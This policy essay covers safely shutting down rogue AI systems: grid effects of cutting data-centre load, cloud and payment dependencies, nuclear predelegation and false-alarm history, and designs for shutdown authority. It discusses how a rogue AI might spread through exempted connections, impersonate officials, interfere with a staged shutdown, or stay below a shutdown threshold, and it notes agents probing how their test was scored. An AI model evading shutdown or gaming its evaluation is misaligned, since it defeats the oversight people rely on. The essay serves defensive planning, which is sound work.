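Suppose a grid has 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in its spinning machines and suddenly loses 3,200 megawatts (MW) of demand. Its frequency starts to rise by 0.48 Hz per second. In a grid with ten times as much stored energy, the same loss would raise it by only 0.048 Hz per second. (These are illustrative figures, and the rise slows once the controls respond.)

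Real events fit this pattern. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) describes a sudden loss of about 1,600 MW of demand in Texas in December 2022, mostly from customers other than data centers, that raised the frequency to 60.235 Hz. In July 2024, a loss of about 1,500 MW in Virginia raised the frequency of the much larger eastern grid to only 60.047 Hz, one-fifth as far above the normal 60 Hz.

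A sudden loss of load also raises voltage. Power lines lose voltage when they carry heavy loads, so operators use devices called capacitors to raise it. When the load disappears, the lines lose less voltage but the capacitors keep raising it. Equipment at other sites may detect the high voltage and disconnect too, which adds to the loss of load.

### What happened in Virginia

*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains the July 2024 event. A part failed on a transmission line, and automatic attempts to restore the line caused six very brief voltage drops within 82 seconds. Many data centers had controls that moved them to backup power after three drops in a minute and kept them there until someone switched them back.

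About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid at the third drop and stayed off for hours. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators turned off capacitors to bring it down. The grid suffered no serious harm.

A larger loss followed on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, and the Virginia utility Dominion. A conductor came loose on another transmission line, and data centers moved almost 3,000 MW of demand to backup power. About a minute later, the resulting high voltage caused about 1,100 MW more to disconnect. In total, the grid lost about 3,800 MW of demand, well above the 3,100 MW in an early secondhand account.

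The grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. Switching off one large data center is therefore unlikely to black out the eastern United States, but this is weaker evidence that many could be shut down safely at once.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such losses happen in seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, that set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They include finding out how fast each data center can raise or lower its demand and setting up direct communication for emergency instructions. Officials could use the same contacts to coordinate a shutdown order, but the alert makes none of these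 actions mandatory.

In July, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for data centers by December 31, 2026. PJM says those standards will not set minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance. It expects those requirements in 2027.

### How large AI sites compare

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the largest sites can draw. Its figures cover computing equipment but not cooling, so the table adds 20 to 40 percent for cooling. The estimates could easily be wrong by a third, and sites don't always run at full power.

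| Site or event | Demand |
|---|---|
| Largest AI site today, New Carlisle, Indiana | About 1,250–1,450 MW |
| Virginia loss, July 2024 | About 1,500 MW |
| Largest planned site, in Wisconsin, due in 2028 | About 2,700–3,200 MW |
| Safe limit for a sudden loss in Texas | 3,200 MW |
| Three largest AI sites today, combined | About 3,400–3,900 MW |
| Virginia loss, July 2026 | About 3,800 MW |

Shutting down New Carlisle at full power would therefore cause a disturbance about the size of the 2024 event. The three largest sites, in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, together match the 2026 event, but shutting down all three would not put the whole loss on one grid, because the Texas grid is separate from the other two states'.

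Texas has less room for error. *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), a notice from the state's grid operator, ERCOT, warns that a single disturbance could disconnect more load than the grid can safely lose from any of four groups of large customers. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) estimates that each group could drop 5,438 to 5,957 MW if its sites were using all the power ERCOT had approved. Each group was using less than 3,200 MW when ERCOT did the study. An emergency order covering many Texas data centers could cause a similar loss if every operator obeyed in the same minute.

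The danger is much smaller if operators reduce demand in stages. Cutting 3,000 MW over 30 minutes removes 100 MW a minute. In July 2026, PJM recovered from an unexpected loss of 3,800 MW at an average of more than 400 MW a minute. Advance notice would help most when demand is already low, because some generators may be unable to reduce their output further.

Half an hour might be far too long to leave a rogue AI running. Officials could have the operator disconnect the site from outside networks immediately, then stop the machines in stages. That would limit the AI's chances to spread while protecting the grid. Some sites might still need a faster shutdown, for instance if the AI could interfere with a staged one.

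Suspending a model can affect the grid even if the site's power stays on, because chips use much less power when idle. If one model occupied most of a very large site, stopping it could cut electricity demand by hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

Restarting data centers requires the same care. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by an Amazon engineer, argues that they should return to the grid on a schedule that generators can follow. Amazon has an interest in shaping the rules, but NERC's review also recommends a controlled return.

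### Cloud services and payments

A data center that runs AI may also run a bank's app or a hospital's scheduling system. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell roughly three-fifths of the world's cloud computing, so many apparently separate services depend on the same few companies.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in Northern Virginia on October 20, 2025. Two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database service. Amazon fixed the address within about three hours, but the resulting problems took around 15 hours to resolve. Customers had trouble using several British banks, the messaging service Signal, and payment apps such as Venmo. Some services outside Virginia also failed because parts of AWS's worldwide system depended on that region. Shutting down data centers in one place could therefore cause failures elsewhere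 that officials did not expect.

CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses from the AWS failure at $38 million to $581 million. After the CrowdStrike failure, the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that.

Insured losses understate the total because many policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours and small businesses often have no coverage. The figures also leave out harm to individuals, such as a family that couldn't buy groceries or a patient who missed an appointment. The estimate of direct losses, however, is too high if it counts sales that companies made up later.

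The insurance market Lloyd's and the modeling firm AIR estimated in 2018 that losing a leading US cloud provider for three to six days would cost roughly $7 billion to $15 billion. Companies use the cloud far more today, so the cost would probably be higher.

Suppose a data-center shutdown cost $5.4 billion, as much as the CrowdStrike failure, and would avert 30 percent of a $1 trillion loss. Under the earlier formula for the evidence threshold, the shutdown would be worth ordering if the probability of danger was above 1.8 percent. If it cost $15 billion, the threshold would be 5 percent. Neither calculation includes a value for deaths.

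The Rogers failure stopped debit payments across Canada, including for people who used other carriers, because the national debit network, Interac, relied on Rogers. Interac later arranged a second supplier. Shops can also accept cash or let card terminals store payments until the network returns, although they risk not getting paid for the stored transactions. Sweden's central bank set a target of July 2026 for letting people buy essentials such as food and medicine by card during a network failure.

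### Services that depend on AI models

Nobody has published a count of the essential services that would stop working if a particular AI model went offline. Hospitals use AI to write up doctors' notes, and some US emergency call centers use it for translation or to handle non-urgent calls. US regulators have authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, but most rely on specialized models that would keep working if a leading chatbot were suspended.

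The harm from a shutdown would depend less on how many services use a model than on whether they can manage without it. A doctor who loses an AI note-taker can type the notes. A hospital that relies on AI to catch dangerous prescriptions, and has cut its pharmacy staff, would lose a safety check. Its managers may not know which model the software uses, because the company that sold it can change models at any time.

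The June 2026 order against Anthropic provides little evidence on this point, because Fable 5 was too new for many customers to depend on it. Suspending a model that had been part of hospital or utility software for a year could do much more harm. Customers could move to a competitor, but a sudden rush of users might overload it.

Governments could find out before an emergency how much essential services depend on AI models. EU rules already require banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and identify the ones that support critical functions. A similar register for hospitals, utilities and emergency services could record which AI model each product uses, what happens when the model stops and how long staff can work without it. Officials could then estimate the harm from suspending a model instead of assuming that there would be almost none.

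### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the main measures from the least likely collateral harm to the most. The order is a judgment, and the length of an outage could change it. A week without a widely used model might do more harm than ten minutes without one data center.

| Measure | Who would be harmed | What would lower the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account or throttling | One customer, or users who get slower answers | A quick way to correct mistakes |
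| Model suspension | People who rely on products built on the model | A tested switch to an older or competing model |
| Staged shutdown of a site used only for AI | Users of every model there | Spare capacity elsewhere; notice to the grid operator |
| Shutdown of a shared data center | Other tenants, such as banks and hospitals | Stopping only the affected machines; copies of services in another region |
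| Sudden power cut to one or more large sites | The same users and tenants, and possibly other electricity customers | Staged reductions; someone on site to stop the machines |
| Regional disconnection | Nearly everyone in the area, including people who need an ambulance | Working emergency calls; local medical records; offline payments |
| National disconnection | The whole country, and foreign users of its services | The same protections nationwide; warnings to other governments |
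| Global shutdown | Most of the world | Local stocks of food, medicine and fuel |

The best protection is backups that work without a network, such as paper charts, local copies of medical records, hospital generators and cash. They reduce the collateral harm and, unlike exemptions from the shutdown, don't give a rogue AI another route to spread.

Emergency voice calls are one of the safer exemptions from a shutdown. A rogue AI would have trouble copying itself through an ordinary phone call, though it could flood the lines or impersonate officials. Carriers should limit the exemption to emergency numbers and keep these calls separate from general internet access.

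Banks could keep exchanging payment instructions if their systems accepted only a fixed format from approved machines. A rogue AI could send far less this way than over an open internet connection, but it could still steal money if it had taken over a bank's computer. Transaction limits and human approval for large payments would reduce that risk.

Giving hospitals full internet access would be much riskier. Before WannaCry, NHS cybersecurity staff had inspected 88 of England's 236 trusts, and none had passed. A rogue AI could use a poorly protected hospital to reach the outside world. Hospitals would be safer with local records and a few restricted connections for urgent needs, such as sending scans to a specialist.

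The engineers restoring the network need a connection too, as Rogers discovered. That connection would be especially valuable to a rogue AI because it gives access to the equipment that controls everyone else's connections. Network companies should therefore build it on separate equipment and require a person at the site to approve any major change.

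## Should the power to order a shutdown be delegated in advance, as nuclear launch authority was?

From the late 1950s, a few senior American commanders held secret authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack began and they could not reach the President in time. This is called predelegation, where a leader gives a subordinate permission in advance to act under stated conditions. A government could do the same with AI shutdowns, so that officials don't lose an hour trying to reach a cabinet secretary while a system copies itself. The nuclear record gives some support for delegating limited, reversible steps, but much less for delegating drastic ones.

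### Always and never

Nuclear strategists call this difficulty the "always-never dilemma". Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that political leaders wanted nuclear weapons always to be ready for use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without permission. A lock that opens only with a code from Washington makes an unauthorized launch harder, but it also prevents an authorized launch if Washington has been destroyed. Giving the local commander the code keeps an authorized launch possible but makes an unauthorized one easier.

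Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians keep tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. Predelegation formally meets this demand because the commander carries out instructions the President has already approved, but in practice the commander decides whether the conditions for acting on them have been met.

With an AI shutdown, failing at "always" means a missed alarm and failing at "never" means a false alarm.

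### What Eisenhower authorized

In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower first approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons to defend US territory against air attack. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorization, which officials spent about three years turning into instructions for commanders. The National Security Archive, a research institute that gets government secrets released, published those instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), with some passages still blacked out.

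Nuclear launch authority went to the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. Feaver and Geers put the number at up to seven commanders between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They could act only if there was no time to get a decision from the President or his successor and the attack was major, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or a large assault, nuclear or conventional, on American forces abroad. If Soviet-bloc troops had overrun US forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

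Other limits would suit a shutdown law. A commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the President. A 1957 draft, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, allowed the use of only as many weapons as necessary and required an immediate report. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to authenticate any report of a nuclear attack on the United States and to tell his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

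Eisenhower worried about loose wording and kept tightening it. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving this authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

Careful drafting could not control how a commander read the evidence. In 1957, General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which goes well beyond responding to an attack.

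Secrecy also let a serious flaw survive for years. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions, code-named Furtherance. According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), by 1968 they required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. In October 1968, Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the instructions. "This was dangerous," his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him. Under the new instructions, commanders could order a limited response against the country responsible, and had to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

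President Johnson had already missed the problem in March 1964, when he reviewed and approved an updated version. The government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of the authority in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any of it survives.

### Britain's letters and the Soviet bunker

Britain's prime minister writes by hand in advance to the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine, explaining what to do if a nuclear war has destroyed the government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the crew presumably destroys it unread at the end of the tour. This secrecy keeps an enemy from planning around the instructions, but it also keeps anyone from testing them or pointing out a mistake. That would be a severe handicap for an AI shutdown, which involves many technical details.

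The Soviet Union went further toward automation. Its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could retaliate, so in the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the system could act under conditions such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile force. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that this power rested with so few people and so much automation.

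Mark Nitzberg described chips that would stop working if they didn't receive a regular signal. Like Perimeter, they would respond to lost contact, but a mistake would be less dangerous because it would stop a computation rather than start a war. However, an attacker who blocked the signal could shut down every data center that used the chips.

### How the warning systems went wrong

The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this cross-check a critical feature of the design. It works because the two kinds of sensor give false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame in satellite data, but radar will find nothing there. A dead rocket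 falling out of orbit can look like an incoming missile on radar, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom (1979) recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had reported, "with high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body in low orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

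Four later alarms are better known.

| Date | What the system reported | What caused it | Who doubted it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A massive Soviet missile attack | Exercise data in the live US warning system | Officers at US command posts; satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| June 3, 1980 | Two missiles, then none, then 200 | A failed computer chip | Officers at the same posts; the sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense |
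| September 26, 1983 | Five missiles launched from the United States | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer; five were too few, and he distrusted the new satellites |
| January 25, 1995 | One missile resembling an American Trident | A rocket studying the northern lights | Russian officers; it was flying away from Russia |

Each alarm probably lasted less than 10 minutes, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, but that was long enough for some forces to move. In November 1979, at least ten fighter jets and the President's emergency command plane took off, though the President was not aboard. The National Security Archive connects this alarm with a story in which Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski was going to phone Carter, Odom called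 a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. But Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the calls may have happened on a different night.

In the 1980 false alarm, the sensors worked correctly, but a chip failed in equipment that sent messages from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning center, to other command posts. Those messages normally carried zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some zeros with twos. The Strategic Air Command also received some data directly from the sensors, and that data showed no attack. Its duty officer still sent bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions were to do so on any indication of an attack. The Pentagon later told duty officers to compare the two sources first under most conditions. Officials deciding on an AI shutdown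 would also need direct access to the underlying records, because a summary of accurate records can still be wrong.

Most doubtful signals did not get as far as these. From January 1979 to June 1980, US officers held 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America. They held four at the second level, which brought in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and none at the third, which would have included the President. One second-level conference concerned real Soviet missiles on a training launch. The projected path of one missile seemed to include Alaska and part of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that he joined the call within a minute and that it ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in the Soviet Union.

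Petrov had less evidence. Chatham House reports that his system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he did not think that level of certainty was technically possible. Bad weather prevented a visual check. He later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50, but he reported a false alarm. He was covering for a sick colleague that night, and his engineering background may have made him more willing to question the computer.

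Some of Petrov's reasons for judging the warning false were weak. Physics Today notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual, but the radars could not have detected real missiles until minutes later, so the lack of a detection at first proved little. His best-known argument was that nobody would start a war with five missiles. If the sunlight that caused the false alarm had produced hundreds of flashes, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack. Accounts also differ on whether the warning went automatically to the Soviet general staff, so Petrov may not have been the only person who could have stopped a retaliatory launch.

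People disagree even more about the 1995 alarm. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and Smithsonian Magazine describes him conferring with advisers before deciding that the rocket was harmless. It fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch. In Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, says the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the following day. He rates the danger at 3 out of 10. There is less dispute that the scientists had notified Russia of the launch but the notice had not reached the radar crews. An AI company that warned the government about a large hacking test would likewise need the warning to reach whoever was on duty.

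Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, thinks officials were too quick to blame cheap chips and wrong tapes, and that the same errors could have ended much worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Sagan's argument is stronger, because a few alarms that ended well don't show that the next one will. Still, the Americans divided authority sensibly. Duty officers could start engines on weak evidence, but in none of these cases could they start a war on it. A similar division for AI would let junior officials suspend a model after one alarm, even though the danger may well be imaginary, as the earlier base-rate example showed. Only more senior people with better evidence could order a broad shutdown.

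An AI version of the two-sensor rule would check evidence the system can write, such as a developer's logs, against evidence it cannot easily alter. If the logs showed an agent copying itself, a network company's traffic records or a meter showing that supposedly idle chips were drawing full power could confirm that something was running.

### Predelegation in cyber conflict

Feaver and Geers used nuclear history to ask whether military cyber commanders should receive authority in advance, as nuclear commanders did. They find three good reasons for it: attacks can move faster than leaders can confer, the methods are often new, and few politicians understand the technology. Some attacks would be too fast even for a commander who already had authority, so defenders would have to rely on automatic responses.

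They also find two reasons for caution. A cyberattack is harder to trace than a missile because a hacker can hide behind computers in several countries, so a commander might retaliate against the wrong country. And most cyberattacks do too little damage to justify the risk of letting a subordinate start a conflict.

Feaver and Geers would delegate defense more readily than attack. A defender can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it, and system administrators already have the authority to do so on their own networks. By contrast, when the US government removed a malicious program called Coreflood from users' infected computers in 2011, it first notified the users and got their authorization. If a commander had to stop a foreign computer during an attack, Feaver and Geers would prefer ending only the malicious process, because the same computer might also support another country's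 hospitals or utilities.

For AI, this reasoning favors giving a developer's staff broad freedom to suspend models on the developer's machines. It gives less support to a standing power to close other people's buildings. It also overlooks that an official must know which model to suspend, whereas an administrator can block an attack at the edge of the network. In the Hugging Face case, for days nobody outside OpenAI knew which model it was.

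Little is publicly known about what US cyber commanders may do without asking for approval. A 2012 directive from President Obama, leaked by Edward Snowden, let the defense secretary take emergency defensive action if there was no time to get the President's approval and significant consequences were unlikely. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum that reportedly made it easier for the Pentagon to approve operations. A law passed that year lets the President and defense secretary authorize Cyber Command to disrupt sustained cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, but only in foreign networks. No publicly known part of these rules gives a commander the power to turn off an American company's data center.

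### The order to land every plane

On September 11, 2001, a civilian official, Ben Sliney, ordered one of the largest emergency shutdowns in US history. It was his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) command center, which coordinates air traffic across the country. At about 9:42 a.m. he learned that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and soon afterward he ordered controllers to have all of the roughly 4,500 aircraft in the air land at the nearest airport. All commercial and private flights had landed by 12:16 p.m. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) describes the shutdown as the first unplanned closure of US airspace.

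The Department of Transportation said Secretary Norman Mineta had ordered the grounding at 9:25. AIN (2007), an aviation news outlet, disputes this and shows that the shutdown grew in stages. Controllers in New York had stopped departures in their region at 9:06, without any national order. AIN says the command center improvised, using common sense and the best information people had.

Sliney needed no emergency statute, because the FAA controls the use of the airspace by law and its controllers routinely give pilots binding instructions. He used this everyday power on a scale nobody had tried. It had an advantage over most of the laws a government might stretch to cover AI, because pilots were already used to obeying controllers.

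The grounding was expensive, but nobody seems to have measured its cost separately from that of the attacks. Congress soon offered airlines up to $5 billion for losses from the grounding and from the drop in business over the rest of the year. Other countries bore some of the burden. The Canadian town of Gander, with about 10,000 people, took in 38 airliners carrying more than 6,500 people. Flights resumed gradually two days after the grounding.

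Sliney told the 9/11 Commission that nobody had criticized him directly for the decision. But he made it during a real attack, and an official who grounded 4,500 planes over a computer fault could expect criticism.

The request for military help that morning went much worse. Under FAA procedures, it had to go through headquarters. When the command center asked whether anyone wanted fighter jets to intercept United Flight 93, an official at headquarters replied, "everybody just left the room". The passengers fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed in Pennsylvania before the military could have intercepted it.

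Delegated authority is of little use to someone who does not know that he has it, and nearly three years later Sliney was still unsure of his. An unidentified plane was approaching New York, and NORAD asked whether he was requesting a military response. He did not know if he was allowed to, and by the time he got an answer several minutes later, the plane had passed Manhattan. It turned out to be on a harmless photography flight.

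### Differences between a missile launch and an AI shutdown

Nuclear predelegation was mainly meant for cases where the president was dead or out of contact. In an AI emergency the President would probably be alive and reachable, which weakens the legal case for acting without him. But he might need an hour to understand the problem, and a shutdown can lose most of its value in that time. This makes the practical case for predelegation stronger than it is for nuclear retaliation, where a country whose missiles are safe in submarines loses much less by waiting.

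A mistaken shutdown also does less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. People can restart a model or reopen a data center, though some harm would be permanent, such as the death of a patient whose ambulance never came. This is the best argument for delegating more freely than Eisenhower did, and it applies far better to suspending a model than to disconnecting a region.

A general could give a launch order to his own forces, but a US official would usually have to give a shutdown order to a private company, perhaps to a night-shift engineer who has never heard of the official. The engineer would need a way to check that the order was genuine, because a criminal could impersonate the government to take a rival or a bank offline, and an AI system that could imitate voices might do the same. Codes can prove who sent an order, but not that the sender was right to send it. Feaver and Geers point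 out that a nuclear commander with delegated authority had to be able to make even an unauthorized order look valid to everyone below him.

An adversary might also exploit the rules. If a law required a shutdown whenever an AI agent entered three power companies' networks, a hostile government could stage three break-ins that looked like the work of an American model, and the US government would then take the model offline. That would be much easier than faking hundreds of missile launches on both satellites and radars. A capable AI system might also avoid a shutdown by stopping at two companies. OpenAI's agents put much of their effort in July into finding out how their test was scored, so it is reasonable to expect others to look for a shutdown threshold.

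Keeping everything secret would risk repeating Furtherance, in which a bad rule lasted for years because few people could read it. A sensible compromise would be to publish who can give the order, how long it lasts and how to challenge it, while keeping the detection methods and exact technical thresholds secret. A few outsiders with security clearances could check the secret part.

### Who should hold the power

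The table compares five designs. The speeds are rough judgments and assume that somebody has already found the system.

| Design | Speed | False alarms | Abuse | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | Minutes, if the official answers | Depend on one person's judgment | Easiest to use against a critic or a disliked company | Clear, since one person decided |
| Two officials who must agree | Slower; one absence blocks the order | Fewer, if they check different evidence | Harder, unless one can fire the other | Each can blame the other unless both give written reasons |
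| Company acts first | Seconds to minutes on its own machines | Few, because a shutdown costs it money; missed alarms are the bigger risk | It could hide an incident, or cut off a rival it hosts | Weak unless it must report what it did |
| Judge on call | Perhaps an hour or more | Some protection, though the judge may hear only one side | Strongest protection against political misuse | A written order that others can appeal |
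| Automatic trigger | Seconds | Most likely, especially if someone imitates the signal | No motive of its own, but whoever sets the threshold could rig it | Unclear unless someone signs for the settings |

Requiring two officials to agree brings back the always-never dilemma, because it reduces mistaken shutdowns but blocks more of the necessary ones. Suppose each official makes the wrong call 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree, they approve 1 percent of false alarms (0.1 × 0.1) but reject 19 percent of real ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If either can act alone, they reject 1 percent of real alarms but approve 19 percent of false ones.

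Adding a third official and letting any two give the order is better on both counts. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so they would approve 2.8 percent of false alarms and block 2.8 percent of real ones. They would also be easier to reach. If each official answers the phone within ten minutes 80 percent of the time, two particular officials both answer 64 percent of the time, but at least two of three answer about 90 percent of the time. (These figures are invented.) Most of the benefit disappears if all three rely on the same briefing, so they should come from different agencies and have their own technical advisers.

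The two-person rule in American nuclear forces prevents a single officer from launching a missile and has two officers check that an order is authentic. It does not let them judge whether the President should have issued the order. A shutdown law that copied this rule would catch forged orders but would not stop an authentic order that was unwise.

Letting the company act first is the quickest way to suspend a model. Developers can already suspend their own models, but they are reluctant to. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it found the July 5 intrusion. A law could protect companies from customers' lawsuits when they suspend a model in good faith, and require them to tell the government within hours. The law should give cloud providers less freedom to cut off other companies' models, because some providers compete with their own customers, as Amazon does with Anthropic.

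A judge could review a shutdown order after it is issued instead of before. US surveillance law already allows this in an emergency. The attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent before going to court, but must apply to a judge within seven days. For a shutdown, the limit should be closer to one day, because every day is costly. The government would have to go to court itself or let the order end, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act leaves it to the company to challenge the order.

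Automatic triggers are best for small, short interruptions. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7 percent, and did so four times in March 2020. Traders knew the rule, the pause applied to everyone, and trading resumed without anybody having to admit a mistake. A test environment that cuts its own internet connection when an agent reaches an outside address could work the same way. Shutting down a region's network automatically would be a bad idea, given how convincing the false attack warning of November 1979 looked for its first few minutes.

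These designs can be combined according to how much harm a mistake would do. A company or an automatic system could stop a test, one trained official could suspend a model for a day or two, and any two of three senior officials could close a data center. The power to cut off a region should stay with the President or prime minister. Almost any AI system that made this necessary would have been spreading for some time, so the minutes spent reaching an elected leader would matter less than at the start.

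### Expiry dates and drills

Delegating is safer if shutdown orders expire quickly, because a mistaken order then ends even if nobody wants to take responsibility for lifting it. An order should last long enough for a more senior person to examine the evidence. Eisenhower set the limit at the point when contact with the President was restored, but Feaver and Geers note that handing authority back in the middle of a fast-moving crisis would be hard. A fixed number of hours leaves less room for dispute over whether the limit has been reached.

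The delegation should also expire, perhaps every year, so that each new government has to read it. Johnson approved the flawed instructions in 1964, which shows that approval alone is not enough. Officials should have to test the instructions on difficult cases, such as an accident, a forged signal or an attack by only one of two suspects. Anyone who had tested the 1964 instructions on an accidental Soviet launch would have seen that they called for destroying China.

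Drills can also reveal simpler problems, such as an old phone number or an official who does not know that the decision is hers. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator on September 11, told the 9/11 Commission that agencies needed to practice their shared procedures "very, very frequently". Hart and Goldwater noted that checklists help people under pressure but cannot cover every case. Some drills should therefore include evidence that does not fit the checklist, and reward people who notice the mismatch.

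A shutdown drill should include restarting the systems, and at least one run in which the first two people on the contact list don't answer. It also needs equipment separate from the live system. The false alarm of November 1979 came from exercise data in the live warning system, and the Pentagon afterward built a separate facility for training.
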